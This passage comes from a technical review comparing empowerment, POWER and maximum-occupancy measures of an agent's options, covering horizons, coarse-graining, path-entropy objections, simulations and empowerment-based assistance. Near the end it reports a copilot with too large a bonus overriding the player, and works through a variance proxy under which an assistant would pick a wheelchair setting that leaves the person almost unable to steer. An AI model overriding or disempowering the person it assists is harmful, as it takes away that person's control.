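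The example also shows how much the long-run score depends on the behaviour we assume. An agent that never entered the pit could collect entropy forever. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discount future entropy, which keeps the sum finite, and let the agent choose its policy. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the gap between the scores for living and dying grows without limit under their measure, in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas under POWER it cannot exceed the range of the rewards.

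### From nearby exits to central positions

Between the extremes, a longer horizon typically shifts preference from places with many exits to central ones. For example, an agent that can move or stay put might be in a corridor of 21 squares in a row, with two one-square alcoves opening off the second square from the west end. That second square has four exits but is far from most of the corridor. The middle square has only two exits, but every square is within ten steps of it.

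For simplicity, suppose that exactly one of the 23 squares, chosen uniformly at random, has a reward of 1. If the reward is $d$ steps away, the agent's rescaled future reward is $\gamma^{d-1}$, or 1 if the agent is already there. POWER is the average of this value over the 23 possible locations of the reward.

| Measure | Crossroads | Middle of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, 1 step (bits) | 2.32 | 1.58 |
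| Empowerment, 3 steps (bits) | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Empowerment, 10 steps (bits) | 3.81 | 4.52 |
| Empowerment, 20 steps (bits) | 4.52 | 4.52 |
| POWER, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.261 | 0.217 |
| POWER, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.550 | 0.644 |
| POWER, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.930 | 0.954 |

Empowerment switches to favouring the middle after three steps, and POWER does so at $\gamma \approx 0.67$. An agent in the middle can reach the entire corridor in ten steps, and an agent anywhere else can do so in twenty, so at twenty steps empowerment no longer favours any square. POWER still favours the middle at $\gamma = 0.99$. For $\gamma$ very close to 1, $\gamma^{d-1}$ is roughly $1-(1-\gamma)(d-1)$, so POWER ranks squares almost exactly by their average distance to all the others. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv found a looser link between empowerment and average distance in their maze. The table suggests that it was looser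 because empowerment at an intermediate $n$ depends only on whether a square is within reach, not on how far away it is.

In noisy worlds, lengthening the horizon can also lower empowerment. In Jung and colleagues' example, one state has two distinct actions and a nearby trap, and its effective number of options stays at 2. In another state, the results of the two actions overlap, so it has only 1.71 effective options at one step. At two steps it has 2.17, more than the first state, because the agent can now aim at three end states instead of two. The number then falls to 2.10, 2.05 and 2.02 at three, four and five steps, partly because staying put gets less reliable. Repeating the same action keeps the agent in place 90% of the time over one step, 81% over two and 59% over five.

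Jung and colleagues warn that in continuous worlds the horizon can't be set independently of the noise. The further ahead the agent looks, the further apart its end states lie. If the assumed noise is too small for that distance, nearly every action sequence has its own distinguishable result, and empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere. If the noise is too large, the results of different actions become hard to tell apart. A noise level that works at three steps may therefore give almost the same empowerment in every state at ten.

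### A test of different horizons

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) make a more systematic comparison in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. They tested whether an agent that first learns to seek empowerment later learns specific tasks faster. Their agent had the usual five moves in a predictable grid world. They calculated the empowerment of every square, used it as the reward for a first round of training, and then retrained the agent to reach a goal square, for every possible goal. This took 835 retraining runs for each learning algorithm in this part of the study.

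Schneider and colleagues' map of 32-step empowerment was mostly uniform, since an agent could get from nearly any square to nearly any other in that time. Agents first trained with a very long horizon therefore learned new goals more slowly, as did agents first trained with a very short one. The researchers conclude that each environment has a best horizon $n$ between these extremes.

They compared horizons using only one simple learning algorithm, REINFORCE. With PPO, a more advanced algorithm, pretraining on empowerment brought no clear improvement, so the choice of $n$ may matter less there. They judged each horizon by how well it prepared the agent, on average, for all possible goals. This resembles average optimal value, though they measured how fast the agent learned rather than the best reward it could attain.

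### Is a discount factor any less arbitrary?

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate. But somebody has to choose $\gamma$ as well, and in the example of the two gates, a modeller who picks 0.85 instead of 0.95 gets the opposite ranking from POWER. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand call the discount factor a non-trivial design choice because it sets how far ahead an agent plans. Their results support the idea that a shorter planning horizon can be beneficial, especially if the agent can't observe everything. A designer may therefore pick a low $\gamma$ to improve learning, not because the distant future matters little.

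The reply succeeds if we want to rate a position for an unknown occupant, since nothing about a room determines how patient its visitors are. It is weaker if we are studying a particular agent that discounts its rewards at a known rate. POWER can then use the agent's $\gamma$, while empowerment has no rule for converting that $\gamma$ into an $n$. A common rule of thumb treats $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective number of steps. This converts the switching points at the two gates, 0.71 and 0.90, into about 3.4 and 9.6 steps, whereas empowerment switches at three.

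With a fixed horizon $n$, an error of one step can change the score by 6 bits, because the right gate gets no credit at $n = 2$ and full credit at $n = 3$. A small error in the discount factor $\gamma$ changes the scores only slightly, though it can still reverse a close ranking.

Schneider and colleagues try to give empowerment a slope of its own. Their *discounted empowerment* adds up the empowerment at every horizon, with a factor $\lambda$ that shrinks the weight of each longer one:

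$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k\,\mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s),$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode. In their tests it did better than any single horizon they tried. Performance depended heavily on $n$ but hardly on $\lambda$, so they fixed $\lambda$ at 0.95 throughout.

That insensitivity is probably due in part to the grid. If every square can reach every other within, say, 30 steps, then all the terms beyond the thirtieth are the same for every square and can't affect the ranking. The two gates lack this property because the agent can't go back. With no limit on $H$, the left gate scores $3/(1-\lambda)$ and the right gate $6\lambda^2/(1-\lambda)$, so the ranking switches at $\lambda \approx 0.71$, the same point as for discounted action entropy. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the right gate scores 108 and the left gate 60. Adding up horizons removes the sharp cutoff, but when choices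 are irreversible, someone still has to decide how much a delayed option is worth.

In practice, the available computation often determines the horizon for empowerment. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with $n$, which puts a practical upper limit on $n$. In noisy worlds, an exact calculation may therefore have to stop before the step at which the important choice appears, so that choice adds nothing to the score. Discounted action entropy and optimal value don't face this limit, because repeated updates can carry the effect of a distant choice back through a corridor of any length.

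## How the level of detail changes what each measure favours

Two people using the same horizon can score the same position differently if they describe it in different detail. For example, a hotel guest's state could be their floor, their room or their exact position in the room. *Coarse-graining* means treating several detailed states as one, so it determines which differences count. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) defines it as a map from *microstates*, the most detailed states of a system, to *macrostates*, the groups that a description distinguishes. All three measures depend on such a map, but changing it affects each one differently.

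### Centimetres, metres and octaves

*Differential entropy* extends Shannon's formula to continuous quantities, such as position, by replacing the sum with an integral. If a robot is equally likely to be anywhere along an eight-metre corridor, the differential entropy of its position is the logarithm of the corridor's length, which is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits in metres and $\log_2 800 \approx 9.64$ bits in centimetres. Switching from metres to centimetres adds $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits without changing what anyone knows about where the robot is. For a path that records ten positions, the same switch adds 66.4 bits.

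Mutual information doesn't change, because it is the difference between two entropies, $h(Y) - h(Y|X)$, and both rise by 6.64 bits. POWER doesn't change either, provided each position keeps its reward when we relabel it.

A change of unit adds the same amount to the entropy everywhere, so it doesn't affect an agent that only compares positions, but an uneven change of scale does. Suppose a synthesiser's pitch wobbles at random by a few hertz, equally at every pitch. Measured in hertz, the entropy of the wobble is the same at 100 hertz as at 1,000. Musicians count in octaves, which are doublings of frequency, and the same wobble covers about ten times as much of an octave at the lower pitch. Measured in octaves, its entropy is therefore about 3.3 bits higher there. An agent seeking a varied next pitch would have no preference if entropy were measured in hertz, but would drift towards low notes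 if it were measured in octaves. The mutual information between the control knob and the pitch is the same on both scales.

### A coin and a switch

In Room K from the comparison of noisy rooms, a visitor can enter any of four cells and must then stay there. The room has 2 bits of state entropy, 2 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.80. Suppose each cell contains a coin that this description of the state leaves out. The coin lands heads or tails at random as the visitor enters, and we could add it to the description. Or suppose each cell has a light switch instead, which the visitor can set in the same step. The table also shows results for ten coins or ten switches per cell.

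| What the state records | State entropy (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell only | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Cell and coin | 3 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Cell and switch | 3 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Cell and ten coins | 12 | 2 | 0.51 |
| Cell and ten switches | 12 | 12 | 0.9998 |

State entropy rises by 1 bit for each coin or switch. Empowerment rises only for the switches, because a coin's face doesn't depend on what the visitor did.

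POWER falls when we record the coin because each face has its own independent reward. The visitor can choose the cell but not the face, so a cell is worth the average of two rewards, like a button in Room M. With ten coins, each of the four cells is worth the average of 1,024 rewards, which is close to 1/2. With one switch instead of coins, the visitor can pick the best of eight rewards, which averages 8/9.

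Recording the coin doesn't change the visitor's situation, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.71 comes entirely from the goals we average over. When the eight states have independent rewards, the average includes visitors who care about the coin as much as the cell. If nobody cares about the coin, each cell has the same reward whichever face the coin shows, and POWER is 0.80 again. A set of goals that favours no state in one description can therefore be a strong assumption in another. Turner and colleagues' theorem about states with more options compares states within a single description, so it doesn't settle which description to use.

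With its usual weights, the maximum occupancy principle counts only the entropy of actions, so it gives the visitor 2 bits with the coin and 3 with the switch, whether or not the state records either. If $\beta$ is positive, the value again depends on what the state records. The owner in Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulation had a reason to leave the fence open only because the owner's state included the pet's position.

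### Kappen's objection

The coin shows that recording more can raise an entropy score. But Kappen's argument about long horizons implies that recording everything can reduce the causal entropic force to zero. The argument treats path entropy as a sum over steps. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, it adds the same amount to this sum wherever the system is. The sum is valid if the state includes everything that affects what happens next, because the probability of a path is then the product of the probabilities of its steps. Wissner-Gross and Freer also write the path probability in this form.

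Gravity, springs and other predictable forces don't change the entropy of the next state if the noise comes from a normal distribution. They shift the centre of the next state's distribution but not its spread, and the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its spread.

In symbols, for a state with $n$ components and noise covariance $\nu$,

$$S(x_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[s(x_t)\,|\,x_0\big], \qquad s(x) = \tfrac12\ln\big((2\pi e)^n\det\nu(x)\big).$$

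If $\nu$ doesn't depend on $x$, neither does $S$.

The intuition that a ball on a hilltop has more varied futures than a ball in a valley can be right about the ball's final position without being right about its whole path. Suppose that at each step a ball near the hilltop doubles its distance from the top, a ball near the bottom of the valley halves its distance from the bottom, and both then receive a random kick of variance $N$. After two steps, the final position has a variance of $5N$ on the hill and $1.25N$ in the valley, so its entropy is exactly 1 bit higher on the hill. But the two-step path has the same entropy in both places. Subtracting the predictable movement from the path recovers each kick, so the path has the same entropy as the kicks, which are equally random on the hill and in the valley.

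The same reasoning applies to Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula for the force, which averages the first random kicks and gives more weight to those that lead to individually improbable paths. If a path's probability depends only on the sizes of its kicks, a kick to the left and an equal kick to the right get the same weight and cancel out.

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) takes the same step in a different theory. Once the initial state is known, random fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty about the path, so their size determines the path's entropy.

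### Walls, hidden variables and continuous time

Kappen considers several ways a force might survive, including walls that absorb the system, as the pit does on our grid. Path entropy can then depend on the starting point, but the walls would cause all of the behaviour. Kappen also points out that collisions in the 2013 examples are elastic, meaning objects bounce off without losing energy. A path that bounces is a mirror image of one that passes straight through, so on this view bouncing doesn't change the entropy.

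The mirror-image argument relies on a detailed description. Suppose a kick carries a particle up to one metre to the left or right, with all distances equally likely. In the open, its next position has an entropy of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If the particle starts just to the right of a wall, it bounces off the wall when kicked left, so it ends up within about a metre to the right of the wall either way, and the entropy of its position is about 0 bits. An observer who also knew whether it had bounced would recover the missing bit. Exact measurements of position and velocity would reveal a bounce, but a record of position alone would not.

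The same is true of our grid. One-step path entropy is lower in a corner than at the centre only because the path excludes the agent's attempted moves. If the path includes them as well as the squares, the entropy is 2.32 bits in both places.

Kappen allows that if an observer can't see some of the variables, earlier observations may help predict the next one, and the simple sum over steps no longer holds. He thinks this might explain the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle in the box or the pole on the cart. The 2013 paper doesn't mention that its results require hidden variables.

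In continuous time, path entropy has no finite value at all. For one-dimensional noise that accumulates a variance of 1 per second, a one-second path has a differential entropy of about −127 bits if we divide it into 100 steps, and about −46,000 bits if we divide it into 10,000. Kappen suggests using *relative entropy*, which compares the actual system with a reference system that has the same noise but a different predictable drift. If $u$ is the difference between the two drifts, the relative entropy is

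$$K(x_0) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T u^{\mathsf T}\nu^{-1}u\,dt\right],$$

averaged over paths of the actual system. This can vary with the starting point, so it could produce a force. But someone has to choose the reference system, and Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one.

Wissner-Gross and Freer don't seem to have published a reply. The objection is sound for the quantity they define if the noise is equally strong everywhere and the path records the full state. But it leaves unexplained why the simulated particle and pole moved as they did.

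### How simulations can still produce a force

One possible explanation is that the simulations measured something coarser than path entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could estimate the force by sampling possible futures. But in a continuous world no two sampled paths are identical, so the agent needs a rule for which paths count as similar.

The software index Ecosyste.ms lists an independent attempt to recreate the particle-in-a-box experiment from the paper and its supplement. The program generates random walks and estimates how densely their end points cluster, using *kernel density estimation*, which replaces each point with a small blur and adds up the blurs. The width of the blur determines how far apart two end points must be to count as different. The program's author warns that it doesn't reproduce the experiment reliably, and in one example the particle's next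 step points the wrong way. *Notes On Entropic Forcing*, a personal web page, reports a better result with a third-party program that also blurs end points, in which the particle settled near the centre of the box.

Neither program tests the published definition, because both measure only where the walks end. As the hill and the valley show, end points can be more varied in one place than another even when whole paths are not. If the original simulations used a similar estimate, their results could be genuine even if Kappen is right about the formula.

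Later research makes the substitution explicitly. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, start from the same definition of path entropy but score each sampled walk by its *radius of gyration*, which measures how far its positions spread around their average. Their 2017 preprint, *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, uses the square of this radius in place of the inverse of the path's probability.

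In a two-step walk on a line, where steps to the left and right are equally likely, the walks 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 0 both have a probability of 1/4. But their squared radii are 2/3 and 2/9, so the first scores three times as high. When neighbours block an agent's imagined walks, the walks become more compact, and the force pushes the agent towards places where they can spread out.

Hornischer and colleagues simulated 800 agents moving under this force in a square 80 agent diameters wide. When the agents' imagined walks covered less than one diameter on average, the agents were scattered at random. At about 3 diameters they formed short chains, at 5.6 the chains outlined a labyrinth, and at about 10 the agents formed a pattern of cells. Like the 2013 simulations, this shows that room to move can organise behaviour without a task-specific reward, but it doesn't show that the entropy of whole paths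 does so.

Mann and Garnett's version gives every available path the same probability. Kappen's objection also doesn't apply to it, because the number of paths can differ from place to place. In a continuous world, though, one has to divide space into cells before the paths can be counted.

*Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Turner, 2023) distinguishes futures by what an agent would see. Each simulated agent has a ring of $n_s$ sensors, and a sensor switches on if other agents cover at least half of its view. At every step, the agent can keep its speed, speed up, slow down, turn left or turn right. For each move, it computes what it would see along every sequence of moves that could follow, then picks the move whose future views have the highest entropy.

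The agents formed flocks like those of birds, and groups that circled like fish or insects. Groups held together only if the agents looked at least about three steps ahead and had roughly 10 to 100 sensors. Turner explains that outside this range, too many of the visual states score alike.

A count suggests why having too few or too many sensors is a problem. Looking six steps ahead, each of the five moves leads to 3,906 imagined views. With four sensors, there are only 16 possible views, so the entropy can't exceed 4 bits, and many futures look the same. With a huge number of sensors, nearly every view would be unique, so all five moves would score close to $\log_2 3{,}906 \approx 11.9$ bits and the agent would have little basis for choosing between them.

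### The resolution of a sensor

Empowerment depends on what the agent's sensors can tell apart, but not on units. In Tiomkin and colleagues' pendulum experiments, the agent reads the final state through a sensor with random errors, and the size of these errors sets the resolution.

A simple case shows how much the resolution matters. Suppose the agent's push has variance $P$ and a random disturbance of variance $N$ arrives at the same moment. The system multiplies both by a factor $g$, and the sensor then adds an error of variance $M$. Empowerment is

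$$C = \tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{g^2P}{g^2N+M}\right).$$

With $P = N = 1$, the results in bits are as follows:

| Variance of sensor error | Weak amplification ($g=1$) | Strong amplification ($g=4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.093 |

Amplification makes no difference when the sensor is perfect, because it enlarges the disturbance as much as the push. But if the sensor is blurry, amplification makes the effect of the push large enough to detect, so the agent prefers sensitive states. As with the particle by the wall, a preference for one place over another appears only when the description omits some detail.

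Finer time steps are less of a problem for empowerment than for path entropy. When Tiomkin and colleagues repeatedly cut the time step to a quarter of its previous length, their estimate of empowerment converged.

Salge and colleagues argue that the choice of sensors needn't be arbitrary in biology, because an organism gains nothing from maintaining a muscle whose effects it can never sense, so evolution should match sensors to actions. An evolved animal that seeks empowerment would then seek the states where its body works best. This supports using an animal's own senses when modelling it. It gives less guidance to an engineer who can fit a robot with any camera, or to someone comparing two situations for an unknown person.

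The description of the starting state also matters, since an agent that doesn't know where it is can have zero context-free empowerment. But Salge and colleagues point out that an agent can treat two starting states as one without losing empowerment if every action has the same results in both, as with two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper.

### What a coarser description guarantees

The *data-processing inequality* limits what coarse-graining can do to empowerment. Suppose an action $A$ influences a state $S$, and someone computes a summary $Z$ from $S$ without any other access to $A$. Then

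$$I(A;Z) \le I(A;S).$$

The information that $S$ and $Z$ together provide about the action is $I(A;S)$, because $Z$ adds nothing once we know $S$. It also equals $I(A;Z) + I(A;S|Z)$, and the second term is never negative, so $I(A;Z) \le I(A;S)$.

The inequality holds for every way of choosing actions, so it also holds for the maximum. Merging end states can therefore never raise empowerment. Ignoring the coin leaves it unchanged, and ignoring the switch lowers it by 1 bit.

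Ignoring something the agent can't influence can still change its empowerment, though. In the earlier example of a visitor who presses a button before seeing a light, leaving the light's colour out of the end state lowers empowerment from 1 bit to 0. The lower score better reflects the visitor's inability to choose the room.

POWER has no such guarantee if we assign new independent rewards whenever we change the description. Leaving out the coin raises POWER from 0.71 to 0.80, and leaving out the switch lowers it from 0.89 to 0.80.

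The inequality also doesn't imply that rankings will stay the same. Suppose a student can stand at the door of a library with 16 desks or in a hallway leading to four small rooms with one desk each. In either case, the student picks a desk and stays there.

| What counts as a different outcome | Measure | Library door | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The desk | Empowerment (bits) | 4 | 2 |
| The desk | POWER | 0.94 | 0.80 |
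| The room | Empowerment (bits) | 0 | 2 |
| The room | POWER | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If the student picks each desk equally often, state entropy has the same values as empowerment. All three measures therefore favour the library if we distinguish desks, but favour the hallway if we distinguish rooms. An observer who knew only that the student's empowerment was 4 bits would not know whether the student could leave the library.

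### Keeping only a few action sequences

An agent can also coarse-grain its actions. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed *impoverished empowerment*, which builds long action sequences from a few short ones, partly because a real mind couldn't consider every sequence. Salge and colleagues explain that in a predictable world, if several sequences lead to the same end state, the method keeps only one.

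On the endless dry floor, 3,125 five-step sequences lead to 61 squares. If the agent can keep only four sequences and there is no noise, any four that end on different squares give 2 bits of empowerment, even if those squares are adjacent. Salge and colleagues note that a little noise helps because it makes neighbouring end states overlap, so the method favours sequences that end further apart. The agent might then keep the four that go straight north, east, south and west.

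Repeating the process from those four points gives 16 ten-step sequences instead of 9,765,625. These lead to nine squares, or 3.17 bits, whereas the full set leads to 221 squares, or 7.79 bits. The agent has a rough map of distant places but no record of the squares in between. This may be a sensible way to plan a journey, but it would miss a single doorway between two of the kept destinations.

### Learning what to record

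A designer can train a neural network to find a description instead of choosing one by hand. Tiomkin and colleagues suggest using deep networks to learn how a system responds to an agent's actions. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2021), Zhao, Lu and colleagues train a network to represent a system as a linear channel with Gaussian noise, which makes the channel's capacity easy to calculate. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) treats maximising empowerment as a way to learn which features of a state matter for reaching goals.

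The data-processing inequality implies that no summary of the final state can contain more information about the agent's actions than the state itself. A designer can therefore look for a small summary that loses as little of that information as possible. Such a summary could drop the coin and keep the switch without anyone labelling them.

But a summary of what the agent can affect leaves out some things it needs to know. For example, an agent can't influence a traffic light, yet it needs to see the light before deciding whether to cross. The designer therefore has to keep some uncontrollable details in the description of the starting state, even if the summary of the final state omits them.

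The designer also has to choose the size of the summary, and empowerment may not determine what goes into it. With four cells and a switch, there are eight outcomes. A summary with only four labels could record the cell and ignore the switch, or record the switch and whether the cell is one of the first two. Both give the visitor 2 bits of empowerment, so choosing between them requires a judgement about whether the visitor will care more about the light or the exact cell.

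## What agents driven by each measure do in the same worlds

Moreno-Bote's group, which proposed the maximum occupancy principle, has compared occupancy agents with empowerment agents in three publications. In the first, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz, 2023), the empowerment agents kept to a fairly small set of states and actions, both in a grid and with a pole hinged on a cart. The occupancy agents explored the grid and swung the pole about.

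### Four rooms and a pole

The 2024 version of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' paper describes both tests in detail. The grid is the four-room world from the noisy-room experiment, without the noise. The empowerment agent started in the middle of a room with 30 units of energy and followed the greedy rule with five-step empowerment, breaking ties at random. It stayed near the middle, went to the food whenever its energy ran low, and then returned.

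The occupancy agent, with $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, eventually entered all four rooms. When it was short of energy, it headed for food with little or no randomness. An agent rewarded for staying alive spent most of its time near one food source, even though Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made 45% of its actions random so that it would live about as long as the occupancy agent.

The empowerment agent's routine probably comes from its short horizon. An agent with 30 units of energy can't starve within five steps, so hunger lowers its score only when the reserve is almost empty. The food is two diagonal steps from the middle of the room, so the agent can safely wait until then to eat.

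The second test used the same cart and pole as the noise experiment, but every push worked. The empowerment agent planned three pushes ahead, each lasting 0.2 seconds, and kept the pole close to upright with constant corrections. Its behaviour varied little, and the variation came from errors in estimating empowerment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a more precise estimate would make the agent even more predictable. The occupancy agent swung the pole through a wide range of angles while moving the cart along the track.

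### Two uncertain food sources

In 2026, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote added uncertainty about food. Their five-by-five grid has a food source in each of two opposite corners. At every step, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it, so elsewhere it has to rely on its beliefs. A meal adds 15 units to an energy reserve that holds up to 30.

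The occupancy agent visited both food sources and often switched between them. It chose its moves fairly freely when its reserve was above 15 units, or about half full, and headed for food when it was lower. The empowerment agent, looking five steps ahead, found one source and explored only the squares around it.

The most detailed figures compare the occupancy agent with a different rival, based on *active inference*. In this theory, agents choose actions that they expect to lead to preferred outcomes and to reduce their uncertainty. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote adjusted the randomness of the active-inference agent until the two agents had similar lifespans:

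| | Occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent standing on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

They describe empowerment as qualitatively similar to active inference, based mainly on maps of where the agents spent their time, but give no such numbers for empowerment.

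### How much comes from the planning

The two food sources are eight steps apart, so an empowerment agent that stands on one and looks five steps ahead does not count the other as reachable. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the occupancy agent gives an event eight steps away 92% of the weight of an immediate one. With a discount factor of 0.8, which the usual rule of thumb equates with looking five steps ahead, that weight would be 17%. Some of the difference in roaming may therefore come from how far ahead the agents looked.

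Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept that the short horizon kept their empowerment agent local, but they thought a ten-step horizon would take too much computation because they would have had to repeat the calculation for about 94,000 combinations of position, energy and belief.

The two agents' horizons were much more similar in the pole experiment. The empowerment agent looked 0.6 seconds ahead, while the occupancy agent's default discount factor of 0.98 per 0.02-second step corresponds to about one second, so a longer horizon is a less convincing explanation for the dancing. The occupancy agent probably dances because the randomness of its own actions is part of what it maximises, whereas the empowerment agent always takes the action with the highest score.

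The empowerment agents in the 2024 tests also moved greedily toward higher empowerment instead of planning a route. Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz, in a poster with the same title as the 2023 paper, say that empowerment has no Bellman equation because mutual information isn't additive over steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show this with a two-step example. The agent's first action is fixed and leads to one of two states at random. In one state, the agent then picks between two actions, and in the other it always takes a third. The mutual information between the full sequences of actions and states is 1 bit more than the sum of the values for each step.

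That extra bit arises because the second action reveals which state chance produced, so the information runs from the state to the action and doesn't reflect the agent's influence. Empowerment defined with directed information leaves this bit out, so the researchers could have used its recursion to build a far-sighted agent that planned in the same way as the occupancy agent.

### Having options and using them

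Even with equal planning, varied behaviour would be a poor test of whether an agent keeps its options open. Suppose we remove the pit from the small dry grid. All five moves are then available on every square, so an occupancy agent with $\beta = 0$ picks them equally often and spends equal time on each of the nine squares. An agent that greedily maximises one-step empowerment stays at the centre, as before.

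| | Occupancy agent | Empowerment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the squares visited in the long run (bits) | 3.17 | 0 |
| Average one-step empowerment of those squares (bits) | 1.85 | 2.32 |

Each agent scores highest on its own measure. The occupancy agent spends much of its time in corners, where it has fewer places to go next.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that empowerment doesn't produce diverse behaviour. Their experiments support this for the greedy agents they tested, and the conclusion counts against empowerment as an explanation of why animals behave so variably. But it isn't a reason to think that empowerment is worse at identifying positions with many options. One could test that by interrupting each agent at a random moment, giving it a goal, and seeing how well it does.

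### What makes death unattractive

The occupancy agents seek food only because starving would end their future variety, so the size of their energy reserve affects how often they eat. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that the agent in the four rooms ate often when its reserve was small but could ignore food most of the time when it was large.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, argues that this apparent goal depends on an implicit survival constraint. The agent avoids death only because the model assigns no entropy to a dead agent. When a real organism dies, it loses the boundary between it and its surroundings, and the entropy of the whole system rises. An agent that only maximized entropy should therefore favor death, unless it already distinguished itself from the rest of the world. In Kiefer's view, dividing the model into the agent's actions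 and the world's states builds in that distinction. This division acts much like empowerment's explicit requirement of control.

How damaging this is depends on $\beta$, the weight on unpredictable changes of state. Suppose that a living agent always has nine actions with predictable results, worth 3.17 bits per step, and that a dead agent's remains take on one of 1,000 equally likely arrangements at every step. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, being dead is worth 9.97 bits per step, so the agent would seek death. With $\beta = 0$, as in most of the experiments, being dead is still worth nothing, because a dead agent has no actions to choose between.

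Even when $\beta$ is zero, the survival instinct depends on the designer giving a dead agent only one action, rather than several useless ones like those in the noisy room. Empowerment doesn't depend on this choice, because a dead agent has zero empowerment however many useless actions it has and however much its remains vary.

Active inference has an explicit penalty for death, but its size is hard to choose. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate that a penalty of about 1,382 would be consistent with the rest of the model. With that penalty, the agent lived much longer but behaved almost deterministically and used a much smaller part of the grid. With no penalty, many versions of the agent preferred to starve. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose a penalty of 100, which let the agent both survive and explore. The active-inference column in the table above would look different with another penalty.

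### Preserving someone else's options

An agent can also apply these measures to another agent's future. In the pet-and-fence simulation, the owner left the fence open more of the time as $\beta$ rose from 0 to 1. Nothing in that world can kill the owner, so survival does not explain the result.

An owner that maximised the pet's one-step empowerment would also open the fence, because the pet could then choose among more squares. It would do so even if the pet always walked the same circuit. An owner that cared only about how unpredictable the pet's movements were would have no reason to open the fence for such a pet.

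*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes empowerment as a way to help people without knowing what they want. An assistant usually tries to infer a person's goal from their actions, and it can do harm if it guesses wrong. The assistant in *AvE* instead gets a bonus for increasing the person's empowerment. In one example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. Opening the fourth door and one of those two therefore gives the person as much empowerment as opening all four.

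The first test of the idea used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. The table shows how often, over 100 trials, the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps. The average number of steps in successful trials is in brackets.

| Assistant's method | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
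| Infer the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infer the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increase the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the person's real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about where they wanted to go. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure, though people took longer to reach their goals. Goal inference worked better when the assistant had a short, correct list of candidate goals.

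Du and colleagues then had 20 people play a game where they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the landing site. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included a bonus meant to represent empowerment, compared with 17% when it didn't. The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft. In earlier tuning, a copilot with too large a bonus tended to override the player and hover. Players rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

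### When a wider spread means less control

Empowerment would have taken too long to calculate while people played the landing game, so Du and colleagues used what they call a proxy as the bonus. The copilot simulated ten random futures from each state and measured the variance of the craft's final positions. The landing rate is a direct measure of success, so the study is good evidence that this bonus helped these players, but weaker evidence that empowerment itself would help them.

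The variance of an end position $S'$ after an action $A$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S') = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S'|A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S'|A)\big].$$

The first part is the variation that the person's actions produce, and the second is noise. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, it adds the same amount to every state, so the assistant can't gain by changing it. Du and colleagues say that the proxy assumes this and is sensitive to noise that varies between states.

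The proxy becomes dangerous when the assistant can affect the noise. Suppose it can choose between two settings for an electric wheelchair. On the tight setting, the person's steering can shift the chair's final position with a variance of up to 4, and random errors add 0.1. On the loose setting, the steering contributes at most 1, and the errors add 8. For normally distributed steering and errors, the two scores are:

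| Setting | Variance of the final position | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 4.1 | 2.68 |
| Loose | 9 | 0.08 |

An assistant that maximised variance would choose the loose setting and leave the person almost unable to steer. The same would happen with any score that rewards the spread of a person's possible futures without subtracting the spread caused by noise. State entropy, which led the owner to free its pet, is one such score.

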